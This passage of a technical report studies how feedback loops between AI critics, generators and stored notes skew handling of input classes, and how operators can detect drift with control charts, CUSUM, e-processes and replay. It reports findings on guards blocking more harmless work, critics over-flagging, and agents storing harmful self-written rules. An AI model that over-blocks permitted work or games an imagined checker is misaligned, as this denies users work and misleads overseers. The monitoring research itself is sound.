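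The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on business messages with human labels. On 222 messages that an older classifier had mislabelled, GPT-4.1 chose the right label 21.6% of the time without seeing the classifier's label and 11.3% of the time when shown it. On another 219 messages, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label raised its agreement with that label from 11.4% to 18.7%. Each wrong label produced about 0.07 extra wrong labels at the next check, far below the gain of 1 needed for a runaway loop. However, each label in this test affected only one later input, and a note in shared memory can reach many.

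Notes can have a much larger effect per reading. The over-critique notes in *The Memory Trap* raised one model's false-flag rate from about 1% to 60%, though the researchers didn't turn the new false flags into further notes.

*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) comes closer to a full loop. It tested a guard, a critic that blocks unsafe actions by an agent, before and after ten rounds of updates. The share of harmless episodes the guard blocked rose from 3.55% to 7.48% on familiar kinds of cases and from 1.97% to 5.92% on new ones, while successful attacks fell by more than half in both groups. A guard that went through ten rounds with a fixed archive instead of an evolving one blocked nearly as many harmless episodes. Under a stricter blocking rule, the updated guard blocked slightly fewer harmless episodes than the original had. The increase therefore looks more like a trade-off between blocking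 harmless episodes and missing attacks than flags producing more flags.

Giving an agent a memory of answers selected by a biased evaluator doesn't always pass on the bias. In Liu's *Memory Contagion* (2026), a preference for long answers carried over to an older DeepSeek model but not to DeepSeek V4-Pro or, in a single run, to Claude Sonnet 4.6. A preference for references to authority didn't carry over in any of 15 controlled runs. The multi-model comparison used only six evaluation tasks, so it could have missed weaker effects. For loops that act through training, the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's preference for its own outputs grows when it trains on its own judgements.

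None of these experiments started with two equally faulty classes of input, flagged one class more often than the other, and followed both over many rounds. *MemEvoBench* (2026) has part of this design, since it stores each of the agent's answers as a new memory over three rounds while a simulated user rewards unsafe shortcuts. A test of flags would also need independent labels for both classes in every round.

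### What damps the loop

Audit samples move some checks to randomly chosen cases. Suppose the pipeline with 100 daily checks reserves ten for random finance claims and ten for random medical claims, and divides the other 80 in proportion to the latest finds. If finance had a share s of those finds, its next share will be about 0.1 + 0.8s, which is the loop-gain equation with b = 0.8. A share that starts at 60% falls to 58%, then 56.4%, and eventually 50%.

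The drawback is that a fifth of the checks no longer go where the pipeline predicts the most faults. Audits on this scale also don't fully correct the split when the classes have different fault rates. With true fault rates of 10% and 11%, the worse class would eventually get 59% of the checks, although it has only 52% of the faults. *EchoTrace* (2026) found that independent data had a similarly partial effect on a recommender that learns from its own suggestions. When half of the new data came from people's real choices, the biases were generally weaker but still present.

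Correcting for how often the pipeline checks each class removes the remaining distortion, provided that the checks are accurate. The operator has to log every check, including those that find nothing, and each case's probability of being checked. Gao, Wu and colleagues log these probabilities at Pinterest and weight each audited case by one divided by its probability. The estimates are noisy for classes that the pipeline rarely checks, because a single fault counts as 50 if the probability is 2%. The Pinterest team limits extreme weights, which reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias.

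Expiry lowers the gain by reducing how many later inputs a flag can affect. It also discards warnings that are still correct and leaves a shorter record, which is more vulnerable to chance. In the two-class example, a day's record would contain only about ten faults. Expiry alone wouldn't correct that example, because by the time the original 12 and 8 faults expired, the newer finds would also be split 60 to 40. Expiry is also less effective when new flags can extend the period, as they can with OpenAI's account-level checks.

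Temporary decisions tend to become permanent when they have no expiry date. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. Maintainers added exclusions to stop false alarms 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of the exclusions were still in force after three years. These exclusions suppress flags instead of producing them, but a stored warning also needs someone to revisit it so that it doesn't become permanent by default. *Memoir* (2026), a system that stores false alarms from software security tools, gradually weakens memories that prove ineffective and strengthens those that later checks confirm. A critic's stored warnings would need confirmation from outside the critic, because otherwise its repeated mistakes would keep them in force.

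Appeals let a customer or the generator dispute a flag before it affects later work. They take reviewers' time and help least with customers who don't complain. They reveal false flags but not false acceptances, so a critic that learns only from appeals could become too lax, as Akhtyamov's screen did. The reviewer should judge the claim before seeing the flag. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a deployed process that does this. A person labels each sampled conversation without seeing the model's verdict. If that label differs from the model's, a second reviewer sees both and decides.

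### When a class really is worse

Extra scrutiny is right when a class has a higher fault rate. If 30% of claims about private firms are faulty and 10% of other claims are, 100 checks divided equally find about 20 faults, while 100 checks on private firms find about 30. An operator who forced equal flag rates on the two classes would let more faults reach customers. Ensign and colleagues' correction would divide checks in proportion to the measured fault rates, giving private firms 75% of them.

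To find out whether one class of inputs has more faults than another or has only been flagged more, the operator can audit random cases from both, using reviewers who can't see past flags. If the fault rates are similar, the difference in flags came from the flag history or the critic's errors. If the suspected class has more faults, the flags may still have caused them, for example by triggering a fallback to a weaker model. The operator can test this by processing a random part of that class without the fallback or stored warnings, if that is safe. If the fault rate then drops to the other class's level, the fallback or warnings probably caused the extra faults, but if it stays high, the extra checks are justified.

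The size of the audit depends on the difference the operator needs to detect. About 200 cases per class give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 20% at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing 10% from 11% takes about 15,000 per class. Few operators could audit that many, and so small a difference would barely change how they should divide the checks.

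## How can operators notice that a class of inputs is being handled differently?

To notice that a pipeline has begun to treat one class of inputs differently, an operator needs records that separate that class from the rest and show what else changed at the time. *Outcomes* alone won't do, because the same outcome can come from a new model, a new note or a new kind of request. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) names the prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, the user feedback loop and the refusal policy as places where drift can start. A log for the research pipeline could cover them with these fields:

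| Logged for each request | Use |
|---|---|
| Input class | Separate rates for each class |
| Versions of the generator, critic, prompts and thresholds | Matching a change to an update |
| Notes retrieved and account flags in force | Comparing requests with and without them |
| Each flag and its stated reason | Flag rate, and the share caused by failed fetches |
| Route, and the model that actually answered | Fallback rate |
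| Revisions, and claims deleted along the way | Extra rounds and omissions |
| Outcome, including any audit result | False flags and false acceptances |

A fixed rule should assign each request's class before the critic runs. If a model assigns it instead, updating that model will move requests between classes and change the classes' rates, even though the pipeline treats each request as before. The name of the answering model matters in cases like Anthropic's sticky routing, where later answers from the fallback model carry no marker of the switch.

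Six rates cover most of the effects described so far: flags per request, the share of audited flags that were correct, the share of audited passes that were faulty, the rate of fallbacks, revisions per request, and claims per report. Claims per report would help reveal omissions, such as the battery maker's missing revenue figure.

### Why totals hide the change

Suppose a class makes up 2% of traffic and its flag rate doubles from 10% to 20%. The overall flag rate rises by 0.2 percentage points (0.02 × 10). If the pipeline handles 10,000 requests a week and flags about 10% of them, chance alone moves the overall rate by about 0.3 points in a typical week, so operators can't distinguish the doubling from random variation in that rate.

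*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compares two ways to monitor the quality of AI-written answers. When quality fell slightly on one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never raised an alarm, even when a strong critic scored 30% of the answers. A monitor that tested each topic separately detected the fall with the same amount of scoring.

### A control chart for one class

A control chart plots a rate over time against limits that chance should rarely cross. The usual limits for a proportion, given in University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart*, lie three standard errors on either side of the normal rate p, where n is the number of items in each period:

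limits = p ± 3 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

The class in the example has 200 requests a week and a normal flag rate of 10%. The standard error of the weekly flag rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 points, which puts the upper limit at about 16.4%. The operator should investigate a week with 33 or more flags. If the true rate has doubled to 20%, a week will have 40 flags on average, and the chart has about a 91% chance of signalling in the first week.

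The formula assumes independent items. Claims from the same report often share a fault, so the flag rate for 200 claims from 20 reports varies much more from week to week than the rate for 200 claims from 200 reports. Counting reports with at least one flag avoids most of this problem. The baseline has to come from a period when the pipeline was working acceptably, or an existing fault will look normal on the chart.

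Even when nothing has changed, this chart has about a 0.3% chance of crossing its upper limit in any week. An operator who follows six rates for each of 50 classes has 300 charts, and if they all behave like this one, they will produce nearly one false alarm a week. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) warns that engineers who get too many alarms start to ignore or disable them. In its simulations of 30-day monitoring cycles, one common measure, the population stability index, often gave false alarms when batches had fewer than about 200 samples.

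The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm among all the charts. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a week below 5% across 300 charts, the operator would have to wait for 38 flags in the example class instead of 33. The chance of catching the doubled rate in its first week would then fall from 91% to about two thirds. The simulations in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* showed the same trade-off, with far fewer false alarms but often less sensitivity. Operators can reduce false alarms with less loss of sensitivity by following fewer rates and combining classes that are too small to chart.

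### Adding up small changes with CUSUM

A control chart judges each week separately, so it is slow to react to a small, lasting change. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up the evidence across weeks. In the form given by *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), with rates measured in standard errors, it is:

U_t = max( 0, U_(t−1) + z_t − k )

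Here z_t is the number of standard errors by which this week's rate exceeds the normal one. The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from building up in U_t, and the chart signals when U_t passes a threshold h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift the operator most wants to detect. A smaller k detects small shifts sooner but large ones later.

JMP, which makes statistical software, publishes average waiting times for both methods, with k at 0.5 and h at 5. The flag rates in the second column come from applying JMP's figures to the example class.

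| Shift, in standard errors | Flag rate | Weeks to a signal, control chart | Weeks to a signal, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 12.1% | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 14.2% | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 16.4% | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The first row gives the average time to a false alarm. The figures are for normally distributed measurements, so they are only approximate for flag counts. A version for yes-or-no data, the Bernoulli CUSUM, updates after every item instead of every week. According to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), its first major use in the field was to check whether death rates among surgeons' patients had risen.

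A lower threshold h detects shifts sooner but gives more false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing medical risk models, tested several thresholds on 48 simulated runs with an inserted shift. The lowest threshold detected 41 of the shifts but gave at least one false alarm in 11 runs. The highest detected 38 and gave false alarms in 3 runs, but took about twice as long on average to detect a shift.

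*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) explains that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case detection delay only if the operator knows how the data behave before and after the change. Operators often set the alarm threshold h from a simulation or a long stable history. A pipeline that gets a new model every few hours or new notes every day has no such history.

### Tests that allow constant watching

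Operators often rerun an ordinary significance test whenever new data arrive, which makes a false alarm more likely. Li applied a rolling test at the 5% level after every observation in streams where nothing had changed. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

A test based on an e-process keeps its stated error rate however often the operator looks. It uses the same betting idea as the stopping rule for loops, but here the bet is against the claim that the flag rate is still normal. The bettor starts with one unit of wealth, W_0 = 1, and updates it after every item:

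W_t = W_(t−1) · ( 1 + λ(x_t − p) )

In this formula, x_t is 1 if the critic flags the item and 0 if it passes it, and λ is the size of the bet. With p at 10% and λ at 1, each flag multiplies the wealth by 1.9 and each pass multiplies it by 0.9. If the flag rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1

Since the bettor can't expect to gain, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the rate has risen to 20%, the wealth typically grows by about 4.5% per item and reaches 20 after about 70 items, or two and a half days.

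That speed applies only if the change comes at the start. While the rate stays at 10%, the bettor's wealth typically shrinks by 3% per item, and after five weeks at 10% the bettor would need about 700 items at the new rate to recover the losses. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) reports a related weakness in its own monitor, which may respond too slowly to a change that follows a long stable period.

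The e-detectors of Shin and colleagues solve this by adding a new bettor with one unit of wealth at every item and tracking the total:

M_t = ( M_(t−1) + 1 ) · ( 1 + λ(x_t − p) )

The guarantee also changes. If the alarm threshold is A, the average time to a false alarm is at least A items, but a false alarm will eventually occur. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves that, for detectors of this type, the chance of a false alarm within the first m items is at most m/A. To average at least a year between false alarms, the operator of the example class would set A to 10,400. The chance of a false alarm in the first ten weeks would then be at most 19%, and the detector would detect a doubled rate after roughly 200 items, or one week.

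Watching many classes adds less delay to detection here than with control charts, because the wealth grows exponentially after a change. Raising the threshold 300-fold to cover 300 rates adds only about 130 items to the delay.

These tests work even if items aren't independent, as long as the chance of a flag before any change never exceeds p, whatever has happened so far. Setting p too low loses the guarantee, so it is safer to add a margin, even though the test will then miss very small changes. In the simulated streams of *What Changed?* (2026), an e-process gave no false alarms and took about 20% longer to detect a change.

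### When the operator doesn't know what to measure

All the methods so far follow a rate that someone chose in advance. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor look for the change itself. At each step, it uses past texts to guess what has changed and chooses a feature f that should have become more common. It then compares the next text, X_t, with a fixed sample of m texts, Z_1 to Z_m, from before monitoring began:

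r_t = f(X_t) − (1/m) · Σ f(Z_i)

This difference replaces x_t − p in the e-detector. The method can change f at any step, but must choose it before seeing X_t and without using the fixed sample. The guarantee becomes exact only as the sample grows, but 30 texts were enough in the experiments.

One version of the monitor has a language model propose yes-or-no questions about the texts. In a test with restaurant reviews, the researchers increased the share that mentioned ambience from 52% to 88%, and the model soon proposed a question about ambience. This version was the fastest of the practical monitors in that test.

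The most useful test came from the University of California, San Francisco, where clinicians edit clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe. Zhou and colleagues used rheumatology notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update. The adaptive monitors all detected the update sooner than those with a fixed measure. The version with questions was not the fastest this time, but it showed that clinicians had become less likely to restructure drafts or remove unnecessary content. Many of the rheumatologists had also reported better structure and less clutter. The alarm therefore marked an improvement, which is why an operator has to judge the outputs before undoing a change.

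### Correcting the critic's rate with human labels

A steady flag rate doesn't prove that the critic is still accurate, and a rising one doesn't prove that the work has got worse. A small audit sample can correct the rate. *Prediction-powered inference* applies the critic to every item, has people label a random few, and subtracts the critic's average error on those few. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula as:

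corrected rate = r − (1/m) · Σ (c_j − y_j)

Here r is the share of all items that the critic flags. For each of the m labelled items, c_j is 1 if the critic flagged it and y_j is 1 if a person found it faulty.

In the earlier class with many false flags, the critic flagged 29.4% of claims although only 8% were unsupported. Suppose people check 200 random claims from this class and find 16 unsupported, while the critic flags 59 of the same claims. The critic's average error is then 43/200, or 21.5 points, and subtracting this from 29.4% gives a corrected rate of 7.9%. The correction is right on average however bad the critic is, as long as the labelled claims are a random sample of the same class from the same period. Labels collected before an update to the critic can't be used to correct the flags it produces after the update.

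A bad critic still makes the estimate less precise. In this example the corrected rate has a standard error of about 3.2 points, versus 1.9 for the 200 human labels alone, so the operator would do better to ignore the critic. If the critic caught 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, the standard error would fall to about 0.9 points.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a weight that reduces the critic's influence when it agrees poorly with the human labels. The monitor, which can be checked continuously, raises an alarm when the average error rate since the start is reliably above a limit. The researchers tested it on a small question-answering model, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled answers at each step, and inserted questions the model couldn't answer from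 step 200. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the human labels. With GPT-4.1, a more accurate critic, the alarm came at about step 450.

The correction can do worse than the labels alone when there are very few labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) therefore sets a minimum of 15 labelled items for reporting any result. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes far more. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which uses a related correction, shows that dividing the labels well among types of response also narrows the margin of error.

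### Fixed test sets outside the loop

A change in a class's flag rate can come from the pipeline or from what customers send. An operator can separate the two by running a fixed set of test cases on a schedule, because any change in the flag rate on those cases comes from the pipeline.

For the research pipeline, each case would consist of a request and saved copies of the web pages it needs, because live pages change. The test run should use the current models, thresholds and notes, but must not write to the store. Otherwise the pipeline would accumulate notes about the test cases and get better at those cases without getting better at customers' requests. A second test set, made up of finished drafts with human labels for every claim, would test the critic alone. Because models sample their answers, the operator should run each case several times and compare the averages.

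| Flag rate on live requests | Flag rate on the fixed set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Unchanged | Customers are sending different inputs |
| Changed | Changed | The pipeline has changed |
| Unchanged | Changed | The pipeline has changed, but different inputs hide the effect |

The first row has an exception. Flags on customers' accounts won't affect a test run from a clean account, so the operator has to check the log for those flags before concluding that the inputs caused the difference.

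Li used a fixed set of 200 human-scored items to find out whether a fall in scores came from the product or from the critic judging it. After every five live items, the current critic rescored one item from the set. One e-process tracked the live scores, and another tracked the gap between the critic's scores and the human scores on the fixed set. Only a change in the critic can change that gap, because the items and their human scores stay the same.

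Li tested this with two real changes to a critic, each introduced a quarter of the way through a stream of 1,200 items. In one, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and gave scores at most 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor detected the replacement in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on the other, with typical delays of about 500 and 555 items. With only 50 fixed items, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the replacement in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

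In the other change, the critic got stricter instructions and gave lower scores, which made the product look worse. The monitor on live scores sometimes raised an alarm before the fixed set had produced enough evidence, so Li waited for another 300 items before blaming the product. With that delay, the system correctly blamed the critic in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 120 on the other. With a delay of only 50 items, it reached 29 wrong verdicts on the first dataset. The system cost roughly two thirds as much as having the strong critic score every live item.

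The fixed set pools all topics, so it could miss a change in the critic that affects only one. Spreading 200 test cases evenly over 50 classes would leave only four per class, so it makes more sense to concentrate them on the classes where a change would do the most harm. Fixed sets also become dated as standards and customers' questions change. Running the old and new sets together for a few weeks before switching would keep the results comparable.

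### Monitors built for language-model systems

Several recent proposals measure the behaviour of a whole system instead of rates for one class of inputs. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) analyses the chain from a prompt to its response to the next prompt. Its "structural communication coherence" has two parts.

*Communication closure* holds if what one step sends is what the next step receives, after any intended change such as a summary. It would fail if a summary dropped a critique that the generator was supposed to see. *Normalized conditional action contribution* measures how much a message helps to predict what comes back. For a critic, S is the draft it reads, A is its critique and S′ is the next draft:

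ε_A = 1 − H(S′ | S, A) / H(S′ | S)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the next draft has an entropy of 2 bits given only the old draft, and 1.5 bits given the critique as well, ε_A is 0.25. If the critique had no effect on the next draft, ε_A would be close to zero.

Hafez and colleagues computed these measures for 2,171 conversations between people, 58 between one person and AI assistants, and 8 between models. When they replaced each message with one from another turn and kept the surrounding messages the same, the measured contribution fell by 87–92%. The measure therefore depends on whether a message fits its place in the conversation. This doesn't show that it can detect drift, and the researchers state that they evaluated no labelled change point, alert threshold, false-alarm rate or detection delay. Closure held automatically in these logs because the same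 stored message counted as both sent and received.

The method would also be hard to apply to most critic–generator loops. It requires at least 25 turns, while Anthropic's grading feature stops after three rounds by default, so an operator would have to pool many loops of the same class. Even then, a high contribution wouldn't show that the critic was right.

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) presents a monitor for coding agents that needs no access to the model's weights. It compares each user prompt with sentences describing good and bad working habits, and raises an alert if the prompt is closer to the bad ones. On 100 prompts written for the test, its AUC was 0.84, which rose to 0.92 after Wang added rephrased versions of misclassified test prompts to the reference sentences. AUC is the chance that the monitor ranks a random bad prompt as worse than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing.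 Wang reports an AUC of 0.83 in the abstract for separate prompts from real sessions, but writes in the section on that test that the results are still to come.

A more basic limitation for this purpose is that Compass scores the user's prompt, not the agent's response, so the score would stay the same if an agent began to handle the same prompt differently. The alerts also had little effect on behaviour. Across six models, the average safety score was 0.83 without alerts and 0.84 with them, although the alerts made the models better at refusing to go along with invented past agreements.

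*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 measures, including output similarity, tool choice and the rate of human intervention, into an Agent Stability Index from 0 to 1. The index signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows of 50 interactions. Task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. These results come from simulated workflows, so they reflect the simulation's assumptions and don't show how often deployed agents drift.

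Like an overall flag rate, the index can also hide a change, because each measure contributes at most 0.10. If the index starts at 0.94 and one measure falls to zero, the index stays at 0.84 or above and triggers no alarm. Operators could still find the separate measures useful, especially if they calculate them for each class.

Few of these monitors have faced a real change:

| Monitor | Change used to test detection | Real change point? |
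|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Model update of a clinical scribe | Yes, one update in one department |
| Li | A replaced critic and stricter instructions | Real changes to the critic, at a time Li chose |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harder questions inserted at step 200 | No |
| Hafez and colleagues | None | No |
| Wang's Compass | None, only sorting of single prompts | No |
| Rath's index | Simulated decline | No |

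Operators can test a monitor better on their own logs, because they know the dates of past updates. Anthropic's August update, for example, sharply reduced biology-related fallbacks. A developer with enough biology requests could run a monitor on the fallback records from July to September and count how many requests it needed to detect the change. Running it on months without a known update would give an estimate of its false alarms.

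## How can a change in handling be traced to the feedback that caused it?

A monitor can detect that a pipeline has started to handle a class of inputs differently, but it doesn't identify the cause. An operator who suspects a stored note might compare logged requests that used the note with requests that didn't. This comparison can mislead because the pipeline retrieves a note for the requests that most resemble it, so the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to the note's effect.

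Suppose the note about citing annual filings has no effect. The critic flags 30% of reports on private firms and 10% of reports on listed companies, with or without the note. The pipeline retrieves the note for 80 of 100 reports on private firms and 20 of 100 on listed companies.

| Reports with flags | With the note | Without the note |
|---|---|---|
| Private firms | 24 of 80 | 6 of 20 |
| Listed companies | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
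| All | 26 of 100 | 14 of 100 |

Flags look nearly twice as common with the note. Separating the two kinds of firm removes the error here, but an operator can separate requests only by features the log records.

Another problem with comparing the weeks before and after the pipeline saved the note is that other things change in the same period. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints about its coding tool, Claude Code, and eventually found three causes: a change to the default reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write shorter answers. Each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. According to InfoQ (2026), the instruction had passed weeks of internal testing. Anthropic did not discover that it lowered quality by 3% until it ran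 broader ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system and measure the difference.

No critic caused these three changes, but a store of notes adds many more parts that can change unannounced. To isolate the effect of one part, an operator has to vary it while everything else stays the same or varies only by chance.

### Leaving stored rules out at random

In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment on rules that agents had written for themselves. They used the two memory systems described earlier, ACE, with its "helpful" and "harmful" labels, and Dynamic Cheatsheet. Three open models (Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B) worked on simulated apps, online shopping and household chores. In each of the 19 resulting settings, the agent wrote three sets of rules, or playbooks, from the same training tasks in different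 orders.

The playbooks varied widely in their effect on scores. On the simulated apps, Qwen3.8-27B scored 78.4 out of 100 without a playbook. With the three ACE playbooks it wrote after seeing the result of every test, it scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0. The three it wrote after learning only whether each task passed or failed all lowered its score, to 31.2, 17.7 and 8.7.

To find the harmful rules, the researchers sorted each playbook into eight blocks of rules on similar topics, because a single rule rarely changes success enough to detect. For every practice attempt, the equivalent of a coin toss decided whether to include each block. The effect of block j is then a difference between two averages:

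effect of j = E[ y | z_j = 1 ] − E[ y | z_j = 0 ]

Here y is the score of an attempt, and z_j is 1 if the prompt included the block and 0 if it didn't. Because each block is included at random, attempts with and without it have similar tasks and similar other blocks on average. A regression also adjusts for the difficulty of each task. Every attempt provides evidence about all eight blocks, whereas removing one block at a time would take 4.5 times as many attempts for the same precision.

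The variance of each estimate is about 4σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of scores on the same task and n is the number of attempts. A round on the simulated apps had 684 attempts, 12 for each of 57 tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1, so σ can't exceed 0.5 and the standard error is at most about 3.8 percentage points.

In the playbook that scored 31.2, one block of 14 rules lowered success by an estimated 31.8 points. A typical rule required the agent to give a concrete answer whenever it ended a task. Many of the tasks require no answer and fail if the agent gives one. The agent gave an answer on 69.0% of those tasks when the block was in its prompt and 37.5% when it wasn't. Pham and colleagues explain that the model never saw the checker under pass/fail feedback and wrote rules for "an imagined validator". When the feedback showed which tests had failed, the model wrote no such rules, although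 some of those playbooks did harm in other ways. A critic that gives no reason for a rejection may likewise lead a generator to store a wrong guess about the reason.

ACE's own helpful and harmful labels were often wrong. The model had labelled the rule about answers helpful 123 times and never harmful. It had evidence that the agent had followed the rule, but not of how the same task would have gone without it. The table gives the most harmful block from the first playbook in each of four settings where that playbook did harm.

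| Model and tasks | Measured effect of the block | "Helpful" labels | "Harmful" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, apps | −31.8 points | 457 | 10 |
| Gemma-4-31B, apps | −24.0 points | 710 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, shopping | −12.8 points | 133 | 586 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, apps | −5.2 points | 271 | 920 |

The smallest model judged its worst rules correctly, but the two larger ones did not. Across 81 blocks, the rank correlation between labels and measured effects was 0.21. The shopping block made the agent recheck or abandon suitable products, so the agent bought something in 27.0% of attempts instead of 38.5%.

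Pham and colleagues then built a shorter version of each playbook from the blocks with positive effects. They tested the short versions, the whole playbooks and no playbook on new practice attempts, and used whichever did best. This averaged 66.9 over the 19 settings, compared with 55.5 for whole playbooks, 54.1 for no playbook and 53.8 for rules selected by the system's own labels or usage counts. Most of the gain came from having three playbooks to choose from, since picking the best whole one, or none, already scored 66.4. The measured effects matter more in a deployed pipeline, which usually has only one store. Removing bad blocks from a single playbook raised the average from 55.5 to 61.6.

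The whole procedure took 3.3 to 4.1 times as many attempts as writing and pruning one playbook. It also needs a trustworthy measure of success. When the researchers replaced the benchmark's score with a model's judgement, the selection failed for both Qwen models on the simulated apps with pass/fail feedback. For a research pipeline, people would have to audit the reports, because the critic that produced the notes can't also judge whether they help.

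An operator could run a smaller version on live requests by withholding a retrieved note half the time and logging each choice. The operator should freeze the store during the test so new notes from one group of reports don't influence the other.

### Replaying one decision with one note changed

Random inclusion estimates a rule's average effect, which may not explain why one particular report left out a sound figure. For that, an operator can use replay, which means running a recorded input again with one part of the pipeline changed. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, apply replay to single notes in four steps:

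1. Restore the agent's saved state just before an action, including its tools and the notes it had retrieved.
2. Rewrite one note to remove the suspect instruction while keeping its facts.
3. Run the task to the end twice from that point, once with the original note and once with the rewritten one, using the same random seed.
4. Record whether the rewrite changed the next action, prevented a security failure, prevented a rule violation or turned a failed task into a successful one.

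The researchers repeat the comparison three times and take a majority vote on each of the four questions. The last three questions measure only improvements, so a rewrite that makes a successful task fail doesn't count as evidence against the note.

Replaying every note during live use would be too slow, so DriftGuard trains a small model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the replay results. This predictor reads the request, the history so far and the retrieved notes, but not the agent's next action. The table shows how many notes with an effect the predictor caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of notes without one. The agent was GPT-5.6 Luna. The table compares the predictor with Claude Opus 5, which saw a few worked examples. The last column gives the share of flags that are right, calculated with the earlier formula.

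| Tasks | Notes with an effect | DriftGuard caught | Claude Opus 5 caught | DriftGuard's flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 6.4% | 67% | 53% | 31% |
| Driving | 10.6% | 73% | 56% | 46% |
| Mixed agents | 4.1% | 55% | 40% | 19% |

Most of the flags would be wrong at this setting, so the predictor is better suited to choosing which notes to replay than to deciding which to delete. The test data also contained bad notes that researchers had planted, and the predictor's accuracy on an honest critique that draws too broad a lesson is unknown. On the driving tasks, a summary score for ranking the notes fell from 0.61 to 0.47 when the predictor wasn't given the history, which suggests that a note's effect depends on when the agent reads it as well as on its wording.

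In live use, DriftGuard added about 1.5 seconds and 986 tokens per task, and rewriting the flagged notes took about 80% of the time. Direct replay was roughly 20 times slower. It needs more runs as the number of notes grows, because each note needs its own branch. With four retrieved notes and three repeats, one decision takes about 15 runs to the end of the task, three with the original notes and twelve with one note rewritten.

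Even with repeated runs, chance can make a harmless note appear to have caused a change. Suppose a note has no effect, and the generator leaves out the figure in 30% of runs either way. In two independent runs, there is a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) that only the run with the original note leaves it out. Taking the majority result from three pairs would still wrongly identify the note as the cause 11% of the time. Using the same seed in both runs may reduce this error, but it doesn't guarantee similar text when the prompts differ. An operator should first replay the unchanged input several times to see how much the results vary.

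Replay can miss notes that have the same effect. If either of two notes is enough to make the generator omit a figure, rewriting one at a time leaves the omission in place, so both look harmless. Including notes at random would detect both, because the prompt would sometimes contain neither, but it would attribute only half of the harm to each. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent that answered a question correctly with one to eight stored examples in its prompt. From twelve onwards, it copied a doubling operation from them and gave 100 instead of 50. Removing any one of 16 such examples would leave 15, so the answer would probably stay wrong. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 notes have 190 pairs and more than a million subsets.

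Replay also requires an environment the operator can restore. A research pipeline can save the pages it read, but if the changed note leads the generator to search for something else, it will have no saved copy of those results. A live search months later might return pages that weren't available at the time, so a difference between the branches could come from changes to the web instead of the note.

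Other forms of replay help locate the faulty step. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) first replaces an agent's retrieval with a perfect retriever, then also replaces the agent's notes with ideal ones. If the first replacement fixes the answer, the fault is probably in retrieval. If the answer is fixed only after the second, the fault is probably in how the agent wrote its notes. If neither fixes it, the agent is probably misusing good notes. According to the paper, the result points to a candidate stage but does not measure exactly how much each stage contributed to the error. *ReplayLens* (2026) tests whether an entry's score, label or position in the stored history drives a decision. This could separate the effect of a critic's verdict from that of the text it is attached to.

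### Pairing old and new critics with old and new generators

When an update changes both the critic and the generator, an operator can separate their effects with crossed replay, which means running the same inputs through every pairing of the old and new versions, with the same notes and thresholds. In an invented example, the share of private-firm reports with flags has risen from 10% to 26% since an update.

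| Reports with flags | Old critic | New critic |
|---|---|---|
| Old generator | 10% | 18% |
| New generator | 12% | 26% |

The new critic adds 8 points with the old generator and 14 with the new one, an average of 11. The new generator adds 2 points with the old critic and 8 with the new one, an average of 5. The averages add up to the full rise of 16 points, but they hide an interaction:

26 − 18 − 12 + 10 = 6

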